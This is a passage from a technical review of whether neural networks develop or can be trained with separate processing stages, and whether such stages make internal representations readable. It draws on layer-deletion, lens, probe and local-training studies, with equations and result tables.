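which is zero if neither update depends on the other. In the middle of the models, swaps did less harm than deletions, so neighbouring middle layers seem to work largely in parallel. This is a poor fit with the idea of a hand-over from each layer to the next, though layers further apart may still depend on each other.

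Deleting or moving the first layer, by contrast, left the models highly uncertain about every next token. Lad and colleagues infer that this layer is an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run side by side, so the first MLP receives information only about the current token. Swapping the last two layers was just as destructive in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. One possible reason is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of GPT-2 during training and probably makes the model more redundant.

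Ordinary training therefore seems to produce a thin embedding stage. However, the size of the damage is an imperfect guide to where that stage ends, because the later layers had never received input without the first layer's contribution and may have failed because the input was unfamiliar.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements of attention and of individual neurons, and proposed that language models process text in four stages.

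| Proposed stage | Approximate position | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine tokens into words and names | Damage from deletion; attention mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Build features of the context | Probe results from earlier studies; little progress towards a prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common |
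| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Neurons that lower probabilities outnumber those that raise them |

The evidence for the middle boundary comes mainly from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. The KL divergence between this early prediction and the final one hardly fell in the first half of the network, then fell quickly at about the depth where the probability-raising neurons appeared. Those neurons were most common about 85% of the way through.

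The evidence for this boundary is weaker than for the ones at the ends. Deleting or swapping layers near the midpoint did little damage, so these experiments do not show a boundary there. The logit lens also assumes that all layers use the same coordinates as the last one, so the flat first half may partly reflect a different encoding. Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative and the boundaries fuzzy, and they expect stages to overlap. Their curves average over many tokens, and particular kinds of token may follow a different pattern.

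### Middle layers often give better features

If the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, an earlier layer may be a better source of general features. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 text-embedding tasks, which involved classifying, clustering and reranking texts. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT (a transformer that learns to fill in masked words) and Mamba (which processes text with a recurrent mechanism instead of attention). On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

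The comparison slightly favours the intermediate layers, because it compares the best of many with only one other layer. But the best layer would not fall near the middle so often by chance, so this selection is unlikely to explain the larger gains.

To find out why these layers do well, Skean and colleagues computed seven metrics for every layer. The central one is matrix-based entropy. It starts from a matrix $Z$ with one row per token and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix of dot products, $K = ZZ^\top$. In its simplest form, it is

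$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The entropy is zero if all the vectors lie along one line, and $\log N$ if $N$ vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Prompt entropy applies this formula to the token vectors of one text, and dataset entropy to the average vectors of many texts. Effective rank is a related count of the dimensions in use. Curvature measures how sharply the sequence of vectors turns from one token to the next. The other three, InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME, measure whether slightly altered copies of a text get similar vectors.

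In Pythia, prompt entropy dipped in the middle layers, and the dip was more pronounced in larger models. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's changed little. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. Their results for five image transformers support this explanation. AIM, the only autoregressive model of the five, had an entropy dip and its best features in the middle layers, while accuracy in the other four rose all the way to the last layer. But one autoregressive image model is weak evidence for a general rule. The dip also can't fully explain why middle layers are useful, since BERT's middle layers outperformed its last layer without much of a dip.

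Whether the middle layers compress depends on the measure. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises work by Emily Cheng and colleagues on five language models with 4,096 numbers per vector. Cheng's team estimated the dimension of the curved surface on which the representations lie. It was on the order of ten, but it peaked in the middle layers, where surface features of the text became harder to recover and its syntax and meaning became easier to recover. Untrained models had no such peak. The peak is compatible with compression within each text, because a few directions can dominate the variance within a text while the representations of different texts still vary along many others.

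### Useful features need not be readable

There is a mathematical reason not to treat the *Layer by Layer* results as evidence of readability. The metrics all go back to the dot products in $K$. If $Q$ is a rotation of the activation space, then

$$(ZQ)(ZQ)^\top = ZQQ^\top Z^\top = ZZ^\top$$

so rotating the representation leaves the metrics unchanged. The distances between texts that clustering relies on stay the same too. Yet the rotation can mix every unit with every other, so a person who inspects units one at a time could lose everything while the layer kept its score.

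Linear probes are also insensitive to rotation, but a probe at least tests for a property the researcher has named. A good clustering score shows only that similar texts have similar vectors. It doesn't show which features make them similar, and a person might not recognise those features.

### Label information concentrates in some channels

Measurements of a single channel, the output of one filter in a convolutional network, depend on how the network distributes information over its units. In *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information* (*Entropy*, 2026), Issitt, Merino and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on a ten-class set of photographs. They averaged each channel over the image and estimated its mutual information with the class label by binning the averages. Binning fails for whole layers, but it is more defensible for a single averaged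 channel.

In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the two networks for which the pattern is described in detail, later layers held more information about the label and less about the input. With random weights, label information was low at every depth, so its increase in later layers comes from training.

The label information also became more unequally distributed within each layer. One of their measures is the Gini coefficient. If $p_{(i)}$ are the channels' shares of the total, sorted from smallest to largest, then for $C$ channels

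$$G = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}(2i - C - 1)\,p_{(i)}$$

Four channels with equal shares have a coefficient of 0. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the coefficient is 0.45. Trained networks had higher coefficients than random ones, especially in deeper layers.

Issitt and colleagues tested whether the informative channels matter by setting them to zero, then doing the same to an equal number of random or uninformative channels. Removing the most informative channels lowered accuracy most. This held when they rescaled the remaining activations to restore the layer's overall magnitude, so the result did not come from a weaker signal. They then took one class at a time in VGG-16 and removed the channels most informative about it. Removing the 6–8 channels with the top 5% of the information lowered accuracy on that class by about 1.5–2%, compared with 0.1–0.3% for the controls. Removing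 the channels with the top 30% lowered accuracy by 7–19% on the classes that depended on them most, compared with about 0.5–1% for random removals.

These interventions are good evidence that the network uses the channels, but they do not support the study's stronger conclusion that a small subset of channels carries nearly all the label information. Reaching 10% of the information about a class took 14–16 channels. These were the most informative channels, so reaching half would take at least 70. The channels' shares also do not add up to the information in the layer, because the information they carry overlaps.

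Issitt and colleagues also moved the specialised channels into a network with the same architecture but a different random start. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with randomly chosen channels. Someone who had worked out what a channel does in one network therefore could not assume that it would do the same thing in another.

The study measures information about the answer, but most people would want more than that from an interpretable state. A channel that matters for one class may respond to the object or to its usual background, and the channel carries the same label information in both cases.

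Issitt and colleagues also tried to encourage these patterns by adding an HSIC term to the loss at every convolutional layer. VGG-16's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.4%, while ResNet-18 gained little. The experiment compared only accuracy and loss, so it does not show that the extra term made channels more readable. The formula is puzzling because it adds HSIC to a loss that training minimises, which would discourage dependence on the labels. The HSIC term's weight was only 0.00001 per layer.

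### Some depth trends come from layer widths

A property that changes with depth may look like a stage even if no layer has learned a special role. For example, Spiridonov and colleagues found that recoverability by a linear decoder fell with depth in most of their image classifiers. The best predictor of recoverability was the number of directions needed to describe 98% of the variance in a layer's input, divided by the layer's number of output channels. The higher this ratio, the less the decoder recovered.

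For example, the second convolutions in four successive blocks of ResNet-50 have the same shape, but the recoverable share of variance was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The corresponding ratios were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, so the jump in the second block coincided with an unusually simple input. Across the whole network, depth did not significantly predict recoverability.

On average, training a layer's own weights had little effect on the fraction of variance it retained. Across 13 networks, the mean gap between trained and random weights ranged from −0.103 to +0.039, and in ten of them the trained weights retained less. This control randomises one layer at a time and feeds it the output of trained layers, so it does not show that an entirely random network would have the same profile. In VGG-16, the last layer retained 0.98 of the variance after training on ten classes but 0.75 after training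 on a hundred. The difference was almost the same when that layer had random weights, which suggests that the input from earlier layers caused it.

These figures describe each layer's own input, so a value of 0.38 deep in the network does not mean that 38% of the original photograph remains there.

### Where a language model's verbalizable states lie

The most direct attempt to locate readable states translates them into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, mainly examined its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call their method the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to a token's vector would change the final vectors at that position and all later ones. Averaging over a thousand prompts gave a matrix $J_\ell$, and they converted a state into scores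 for every word in the vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's output matrix and norm rescales the vector. The top-scoring words are those the state makes more likely, now or later, averaged over many contexts. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At one token in the middle of the copied sentence, the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the next piece of the sentence. A person can follow these intermediate results even though none of them appears in the output.

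Readable content of this kind appeared between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. The lens output was mostly noise in earlier layers and matched the next token in later ones. Several statistics changed at about the same depths, including how many tokens in a row had the same top word. The borders are probably less sharp than they look, because Gurnee and colleagues sampled only 25 layers, and in some models the transition was more gradual.

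They also acknowledge that the empty first third may be an artefact of the lens. To check where it ends without using the lens, they blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and varied the mixture. In early layers, the network's internal state changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it switched abruptly between one country and the other. This suggests that something changes at that depth, but a person might still be able to read earlier layers with a different tool. The lens also mostly misses concepts that take more than one token to name.

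The same study gives strong evidence that usefulness and readability are different properties. It defines a J-space as the set of states that a small number of lens vectors can reconstruct. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. The study split the representations of particular concepts into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

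Removing the strongest lens directions reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning to near zero in the most severe version, but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Another test used a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. The model used the correct tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about when the events took place. A probe for tense might well succeed in both cases, and so might the model on a task that depends on tense.

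Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also place the reportable states in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary discusses the Anthropic results and draws on exchanges the two had with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, so it isn't an independent replication.

### The baseline for a built-in division

Stage-like structure therefore appears without being built in, but where its borders fall depends on the method used to find them. The logit lens shows a transition near the midpoint of smaller models, and the Jacobian lens shows one 38% of the way through Claude's layers. Layer deletion finds clear breaks only near the first and last layers. A designer who wanted to turn one of these transitions into an interface would have to choose which one.

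None of these studies trained a network with built-in stages alongside an ordinary one, so they cannot show whether enforcing a boundary between stages would help. It might sharpen a vague transition or merely repeat what training already does. It could also do harm if the middle layers work well because so many of them contribute in parallel.

These observations affect how to run the comparison. If a designer puts the interface right after a thin embedding stage, it falls in the region where the Jacobian lens finds almost nothing, and any gain in what such a lens can read may appear only in later layers. The undivided network's last layer is also too weak a baseline. A fairer one is its most readable intermediate layer, chosen with the same measure on separate data.

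## Experiments that train each stage separately

Division by training is the easiest kind to test, because a researcher can train the same architecture on the same data both end to end and stage by stage. Most researchers who have made this comparison wanted to save memory or find learning rules that a brain could plausibly use. Readability was a side issue for them, and nearly all their evidence about it comes from probes.

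### How Greedy InfoMax trains a network

Greedy InfoMax is the method that Löwe and colleagues derived from van den Oord and colleagues' contrastive training. "Greedy" means that each part of the network minimises its own loss without regard to the parts after it. In the speech network, each of the five convolutional layers becomes a module. Module $m$ receives the output of the module below through a gradient block and computes its own vector for each time step $t$:

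$$z_t^m = g^m\big(\text{GradientBlock}(z_t^{m-1})\big)$$

Every module then has its own version of the original prediction task, in which it uses its vector for time $t$ to pick out its vector for $k$ steps later from among decoys. It scores each candidate $z_j^m$ with

$$f_k^m(z_j^m, z_t^m) = \exp\big((z_j^m)^\top W_k^m z_t^m\big)$$

where $W_k^m$ is a matrix of adjustable weights, with a separate one for each distance $k$. The loss is InfoNCE, summed over the distances. The resulting error signal adjusts $g^m$ and the matrices $W_k^m$ and goes no further. All the modules can train at the same time. Once they have finished, the matrices have no further use, and what remains is an ordinary feed-forward network. If a task needs more context, the GRU goes on top as another isolated module.

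The reason for expecting useful features from such short-sighted training is the data-processing inequality. A module computes its later output from its later input, so

$$I(z_{t+k}^m;\, z_t^m) \le I(z_{t+k}^{m-1};\, z_t^m)$$

Minimizing the loss raises the left side, and with it a lower bound on how much information the module's output carries about the module's future input. Löwe and colleagues describe this as preserving as much of the input's information as possible, but that holds only for information that persists over time. Encoding a speaker's voice helps lower the loss because the voice lasts for the whole recording, while encoding a brief click does not help.

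### Probe scores at the top and in the middle

Löwe and colleagues trained the speech network on 100 hours of recordings. They also trained a ResNet-50, split into three modules, on the photographs of the STL-10 dataset. For the photographs, the prediction task ran down the image, from each patch to the patches in the rows below it. A linear classifier on the final representation gave these accuracies:

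| Training | Object class | Speech sound | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, end to end | 80.5% | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| Contrastive, isolated modules | 81.9% | 62.5% | 99.4% |
| Supervised, end to end | 71.4% | 77.7% | 98.9% |
| Supervised, isolated modules | 65.2% | 73.4% | 98.7% |
| Random weights | 27.0% | 27.6% | 1.9% |

Training the modules separately did little harm to the contrastive networks' accuracy. Their small gain on photographs is well within the variation between runs, since the end-to-end accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over four runs. The supervised networks lost 6.2 points on photographs and 4.3 on speech sounds. Löwe and colleagues also tried the strictest form of separation on photographs, training each module to the end and freezing it before starting the next. Accuracy fell to 79.8%, apparently because the later modules overfitted.

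These scores are for the top of the network. To study the intermediate layers, Löwe and colleagues trained a linear probe for speaker identity on every module. In the isolated network, the probe did better on each module than on the one below it. But the intermediate layers of the end-to-end contrastive network did about as well, although their only error signal came from the top. In the supervised networks, however, the intermediate layers of the end-to-end version did worse than those of the isolated version.

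So training the modules in isolation made the speaker easier to decode from early layers only when the loss was supervised. With the contrastive loss, the objective seems to have mattered more than whether the network was divided. Testing for speaker identity may have contributed to this result. A module can reject many decoys by detecting a different voice, so the contrastive loss favours speaker identity at any depth. Löwe and colleagues conclude that both contrastive networks are biased towards features that last for a whole recording.

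They also tested what a linear probe could identify at the interface between the embedding stage and the higher-level stage. Because the GRU is isolated, removing it does not change the layers below. A probe on the last convolutional module, just before the GRU, identified the speaker 99.1% of the time but the speech sound only 50.8% of the time. On the GRU's summary, speech sound accuracy rose to 62.5%, probably because the GRU has access to earlier moments.

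These numbers don't measure whether a person could interpret a module. Löwe and colleagues treat success on both speech tasks as a sign of disentanglement, because identifying the speaker requires ignoring the words, and identifying the words requires ignoring the speaker. However, a linear probe can extract two properties even when every unit mixes them. For example, it can recover $a$ and $b$ from the pair $(a+b,\ a-b)$. Their most direct evidence is a set of pictures showing the four image patches that most excite each of a few neurons at three depths. They judge that deeper neurons respond to more meaningful content. The pictures can't show that training the modules separately helped, because there are no matching pictures from the end-to-end network and no ratings by people who didn't know which network they were looking at.

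### Supervised modules separate the classes early, then stall

The supervised case looks more promising for staged networks, and Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, examined it in detail. They divided a ResNet-32 into $K$ modules of equal depth and trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each module had its own classifier, which averaged the features over the image and applied one linear layer, and each learned only from the errors of that classifier. More modules meant worse results:

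| Number of modules | 1 (end to end) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.4% | 10.3% | 16.1% | 21.2% | 24.6% |

Wang and colleagues then froze the networks and trained a linear probe on every layer. In the divided networks, the first module or first few modules separated the classes far better than the same layers of the end-to-end network. The later modules added little. The end-to-end network improved from layer to layer, with the largest gains in its later layers, and eventually overtook the divided networks.

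Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They treated each residual block (a few layers with a shortcut around them) as a separate unit, the finest division the architecture allows. Class separability in the divided network rose abruptly in the early blocks and then levelled off, whereas it rose gradually in the end-to-end network. Both networks separated the training images perfectly by the end, but the end-to-end network did better on new images.

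Locally trained networks gained little from extra depth. With a cross-entropy loss and one-layer local classifiers, going from an 11-layer network to ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 89.3% to 89.9%. With end-to-end training, the same change raised it from 91.5% to 94.7%. Across the four types of local loss that Sakamoto and Sato tried, the best locally trained ResNet-50 reached 92.0%, compared with 96.3% for end-to-end training with the same loss.

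The high early scores are partly circular as evidence for staging. Each module was trained with its own linear classifier for the ten classes, and the probe repeats that task, so a high score shows that the training worked. Probing for something no module was trained to predict, such as an object's colour, position or parts, would be more informative.

As with Greedy InfoMax, the comparison also changes two things at once, because the divided networks have both extra classifiers and blocked gradients. A deeply supervised network, which has the extra classifiers but doesn't block gradients, could serve as a stricter control. Wang and colleagues mention this design as a puzzle for their results, since it suggests that more discriminative early features should help. They don't include it in their curves, so the curves can't show how much of the early separability comes from the blocked gradients.

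Early separability makes it easier to predict the answer from an early layer of the divided network, but it may make the steps towards that answer harder to follow. If a layer near the input already sorts pictures into dogs and ships, and later layers hardly change the result, then most of the computation happens before the first layer where the probe is accurate, and the later layers contain few intermediate steps.

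### How early modules lose information

The early features were more discriminative, which should have helped the later modules but did not. To find out why, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each layer kept about the input and the label. For the input, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from the layer's features and measured its error. For the label, they trained a new convolutional network on the features and measured its performance.

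In the end-to-end network, the estimated information about the label stayed level from the first layer to the last, while information about the input declined gradually. So the linear probe's scores rose because the label information changed form, not because it increased. In the divided networks, information about both the label and the input fell sharply in the first few modules.

Wang and colleagues call their explanation the information collapse hypothesis. An early module has too few layers to extract everything in the image that is relevant to its class. It keeps the features that help its own small classifier and discards others that later modules could have used.

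"Information" here has to mean usable information, since the estimates depend on what the trained decoder and classifier can recover. Sakamoto and Sato approached the question in another way. They kept the early blocks of their locally trained ResNet-50, up to the point where separability levelled off, and retrained the rest end to end. Accuracy rose only from 89.9% to 90.8%, while a network trained end to end throughout reached 94.8%. Less than a fifth of the gap therefore came from how the later layers had learned, and the rest came from what the early blocks passed on.

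They also give a small example of how such a loss can happen. Points in a plane belong to two classes. Those in one class lie 3 units from the origin, mostly to the right, and those in the other lie 1 unit from the origin, mostly to the left. The distance from the origin separates the classes. The first layer multiplies each point $x_i$ by a matrix $W$, and a local linear classifier $v$ reads the result. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the loss is

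$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\big(1+\exp(-2y_i\,v^\top W x_i)\big) + \lambda\|W\|_F^2$$

where the last term penalises large weights. Both classes are symmetric about the horizontal axis, so a linear classifier gains nothing from the vertical coordinate. Nothing counteracts the penalty on the column of $W$ that carries this coordinate, and the column shrinks to zero. Consider a point at $(-1,\ 2.83)$, which belongs to the outer class, and one at $(-1,\ 0)$, which belongs to the inner class. After the collapse, both have the same representation, and no later layer can tell them apart. With end-to-end training, a later nonlinear layer could have used the vertical coordinate to compute the distance, and its error signal would have preserved that coordinate.

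The strength of the local classifier affects what a module retains. In a small five-layer network on CIFAR-10, Sakamoto and Sato tracked normalised HSIC, a measure of dependence, between the first layer and the labels. The value rose and then fell during training with a linear local classifier, but did not fall with a two-layer one. A linear classifier is the natural choice for a designer who wants a linearly readable interface, but training with one does the least to preserve information that the classifier cannot use.

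### The remedy makes modules keep more

Wang and colleagues' own solution is to reward each module for retaining information about its input. Ideally, the module would discard only nuisance information $r$, such as the weather in a photograph of a car, which affects the input $x$ but is independent of the label $y$. For a module's output $h$, they start from the loss

$$L = \alpha\left[-I(h;x) + \beta\, I(h;r)\right]$$

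where $r$ is the nuisance that $h$ says most about. Nobody can compute that nuisance directly. But since $r$ and $y$ are independent and both affect $h$ only through $x$, their information in $h$ has to fit within the total:

$$I(h;r) + I(h;y) \le I(h;x)$$

Substituting the largest value that this allows for $I(h;r)$ gives an upper bound that a network can minimise:

$$L \le -\alpha(1-\beta)\,I(h;x) - \alpha\beta\, I(h;y)$$

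In practice, the loss for each stage is a reconstruction loss plus a classification loss. Wang and colleagues report that networks trained this way roughly match the accuracy of end-to-end training while using 40% or less of the memory.

The first term has the opposite sign to the compression term in an information bottleneck. Wang and colleagues had to encourage isolated modules to pass on details that would become useful only later, so that the modules would work well together. This makes sense for accuracy, but it moves the interface further from the strict requirement that a representation carry only its intended content.

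Retaining more information does not guarantee better accuracy. Sakamoto and Sato added a term to each local loss that rewarded dependence on the input, measured by normalised HSIC. The layers then stayed more dependent on both the input and the labels throughout training, but test accuracy fell. Sakamoto and Sato point out that a layer can preserve all the information in its input by copying it, without learning anything.

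### Imposed stages can have less distinct roles

One argument for local training is that a designer could give each layer a job and would then know what the layer does. Sakamoto and Sato's measurements are evidence against this for the local training methods in current use. They do note that end-to-end training makes intermediate layers hard to specify and understand, because it controls them only through the output.

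In a ResNet-18 trained end to end, the layers took on different roles. During training, normalised HSIC with the labels fell in the middle layers but stayed high near the output, where HSIC with the input fell slightly. In the locally trained version, the layers were more alike. The same decline occurred in all of them because each had the same objective and received no signal about the layers after it.

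To avoid this, Sakamoto and Sato tested Hinton's 2022 forward-forward algorithm. It gives each layer an image together with a label and trains the layer to produce a long output vector if the two match and a short one if they don't. It then rescales the vector to a standard length before passing it on, so the next layer can't reuse the length as its answer and must base its output on new evidence. Their modified version reached 98.0% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 48.7% on CIFAR-10, and it became less accurate as they added layers. Even if the method worked better, a layer might have a distinct role that a person couldn't name.

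### Wide networks trained one layer at a time

The drop in accuracy from training stages separately can vary. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) proposed in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* that wide layers would have enough room to keep the information that later layers need. They trained convolutional networks of four and eight layers on CIFAR-10 without labels. In the greedy version, they trained one layer, froze it, added the next, and continued until the total number of training passes matched that of the end-to-end version.

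Their main loss, Barlow Twins, compares two randomly altered copies of each image. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between feature $i$ of one copy and feature $j$ of the other, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_{i\ne j} C_{ij}^2$$

The first term makes each feature agree across the two copies, and the second discourages features from duplicating each other. Mansur and Zylberberg apply the second term to the output of a small extra network, the projector, which they discard after training. Units in the remaining layers can therefore still overlap, so the term may not make them more readable.

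They evaluated each network by comparing every test image with 50,000 labelled training images and predicting its class by a vote among the labels of the 200 with the most similar representations. The results below are for the four-layer network at the end of training and appear to come from one run. The second end-to-end column shows an additional test in which the training steps gradually shrank.

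| Width | Channels in last layer | End to end | End to end, shrinking steps | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 256 | 67.7% | 66.6% | 63.6% |
| 8× | 2,048 | 77.3% | 77.9% | 75.4% |
| 16× | 4,096 | 77.8% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| 32× | 8,192 | 75.4% | 77.1% | 78.3% |

At the greatest width, greedy training did better in all three runs, even though Mansur and Zylberberg had chosen the training settings to suit the end-to-end networks. Part of this lead came from a decline in end-to-end performance during training. In one run, the end-to-end network peaked at 77.4% about a quarter of the way through, and the two methods' best results were less than a point apart. In the eight-layer networks, the two methods performed almost equally well at 16×, the greatest width tested. With another label-free loss, SimCLR, the end-to-end network still had a small lead at 32×.

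This weakens the claim that isolation inevitably loses information that later layers need, but it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues. They trained with labels, which can lead an early module to discard whatever its classifier can't use, whereas Mansur and Zylberberg used no labels. Mansur and Zylberberg also measured only classification and geometry, so extra room for information is a plausible explanation for their result, but they did not test it directly.

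For the geometry, they used two measures from recent theoretical work by Wakhloo and colleagues. Both start from the matrix $\Phi$ of covariances between the network's features and the class labels, with the labels rewritten as nine uncorrelated contrasts of unit variance. If $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_9$ are the singular values of $\Phi$, which give the strength of the class differences along separate directions, the measures simplify to

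$$\text{SSF} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2}{9\sum_i \sigma_i^4}, \qquad \text{SNF} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2}{9\,\text{tr}(\Phi^\top \Sigma_w \Phi)}$$

Here $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the features within a class. Signal-signal factorization (SSF) is 1 if the class differences are equally strong in all nine directions and 1/9 if they all lie along one. Signal-noise factorization (SNF) is high if images of the same class vary little along the directions that separate the classes. In theory, higher values of both make classification easier.

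At 16× and 32×, the greedy networks scored higher than the end-to-end networks on both measures. At 32×, the end-to-end network's SSF peaked after 160 of 1,000 training passes and then declined, while the greedy network's SSF rose with each added layer and eventually exceeded that peak. SNF followed a similar course. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that prolonged end-to-end training on a label-free loss erodes class structure, and that freezing early layers may protect it.

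A person would gain little from this directly. Both measures and the nearest-neighbour vote, like the metrics in *Layer by Layer*, stay the same when the representation is rotated, so they cannot show what single units mean. A high SSF also means that it takes several directions to describe the differences between classes. With the nearest-neighbour test, a person can at least look at the 200 similar images and see that most of them show horses. This shows which images the whole vector groups together, but not which of its 8,192 numbers matter or why.

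### Neurons that each have a stated goal

In infomorphic networks, each neuron, rather than each stage, maximises its own objective, which is meant to be understandable to a person. *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2025) defines these objectives using partial information decomposition (PID), an extension of information theory that describes how several sources jointly determine an outcome.

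Suppose a neuron's output $Y$ depends on a receptive input $R$, such as an image, and a contextual input $C$, such as a label. PID divides the information that the two inputs provide about the output into four parts. Redundant information is available from either input alone. Each input may also provide unique information, which the other lacks. Synergistic information requires both, as in the XOR example. The parts have to agree with ordinary mutual information:

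$$I(Y;R,C) = I_{\text{red}} + I_{\text{unq},R} + I_{\text{unq},C} + I_{\text{syn}}$$

$$I(Y;R) = I_{\text{red}} + I_{\text{unq},R}, \qquad I(Y;C) = I_{\text{red}} + I_{\text{unq},C}$$

These three equations have four unknowns, so solving them requires an added definition, usually of redundancy. Researchers have proposed many definitions, some with incompatible requirements. Makkeh and colleagues use one that is differentiable, so a neuron can learn by following its gradient.

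The neuron outputs either −1 or +1, with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of each input. Its goal is a weighted total of the four parts and of the randomness left in the output:

$$G = \Gamma_{\text{red}}I_{\text{red}} + \Gamma_{\text{unq},R}I_{\text{unq},R} + \Gamma_{\text{unq},C}I_{\text{unq},C} + \Gamma_{\text{syn}}I_{\text{syn}} + \Gamma_{\text{res}}H(Y|R,C)$$

Makkeh and colleagues used ten neurons to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They gave each neuron the image and one element of the label, and set a weight of 1 on redundancy and 0.1 on each of the other three parts so that the neuron would mainly transmit what the image and the label have in common. The network reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression.

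Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024) added a hidden layer whose neurons also receive each other's outputs in *What Should a Neuron Aim For?*. With three kinds of input, PID has 18 terms. The intuitive goal is to maximise one of them, the information that the image and the label share but the other neurons do not already provide. With 100 hidden neurons, training with this goal reached 92.8% accuracy on MNIST. Searching over the weights of all the terms raised accuracy to 94.9%, matching end-to-end training at that size. With 2,000 hidden neurons and fewer connections between them, the network reached 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for end-to-end training.

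The search produced a goal that is harder to state in a sentence, so Schneider and colleagues set its weights to zero one at a time and found that four were essential. The most important weight rewarded task-relevant information that other neurons lacked, and another penalised irrelevant information that other neurons already had.

### A readable goal does not make a readable neuron

In these networks, a person can read the goal each neuron is trained to maximise, but that goal doesn't by itself show what the neuron ends up representing. Schneider and colleagues draw this distinction between their kind of interpretability, which concerns the sort of local processing a class of problems requires, and other work on how a network solves a particular task. For example, all 100 neurons in the hidden layer have the same goal, so knowing it doesn't reveal how one neuron differs from the next.

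A training goal that people can understand may even favour overlapping representations. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy was only about 42% with either kind of training, the two most important terms in the goal prioritised redundancy between neurons over uniqueness. Someone who understands this goal may still find a layer in which many neurons partly duplicate each other.

The ten digit neurons are readable, since their weights form recognisable images of the digits. But the weights of ordinary logistic regression look much the same, so this readability did not require the goal to be information-theoretic. It most likely comes from supervision, because Makkeh and colleagues assigned each neuron a digit.

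An experiment without labels provides better evidence for local goals. Makkeh and colleagues gave eight neurons small images in which each of eight horizontal bars was present or absent at random. They trained each neuron to maximise the unique information in its output, meaning information from the image that the other neurons did not provide. Almost every neuron came to represent a different bar, and in the rare failures two neurons represented the same one. Here the goal did produce neurons whose role a person can name, although the training did not assign a bar to any neuron.

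The conditions were unusually favourable. There were exactly as many neurons as bars, the bars were independent, and each neuron's response depended only on the sign of a single weighted sum of pixels. Such a neuron can't compute whether exactly one of two bars is present, although that signal would also carry one bit that the other neurons lacked. A neuron with its own hidden layers could compute it, and might then satisfy the same goal with a code that no one would recognise.

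## An experiment that adds a readability constraint to every stage

Isolated modules each have their own loss, so a designer can add a term to each loss that favours readable representations. Smooth InfoMax adds such a term to the speech version of Greedy InfoMax, the contrastive network with gradient blocks between its modules. Denoodt and colleagues first described Smooth InfoMax in 2024 and published it at ECML-PKDD in 2025. The added term comes from the β-VAE, which usually applies it to a single layer.

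### A Gaussian at every interface

A Greedy InfoMax module turns its input into one fixed vector. A Smooth InfoMax module computes a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of 512 dimensions and passes on a random sample:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies element by element, so the same sound gives a slightly different vector each time. Module $m$ then minimises

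$$L^m = -\sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f_k^m(z_{t+k}^m, z_t^m)}{\sum_j f_k^m(z_j^m, z_t^m)}\right] + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q^m(\cdot\,|\,z_t^{m-1})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the InfoNCE loss of Greedy InfoMax, with the same score $f$. In the second, $q^m$ is the Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and its divergence from a standard normal has a simple form:

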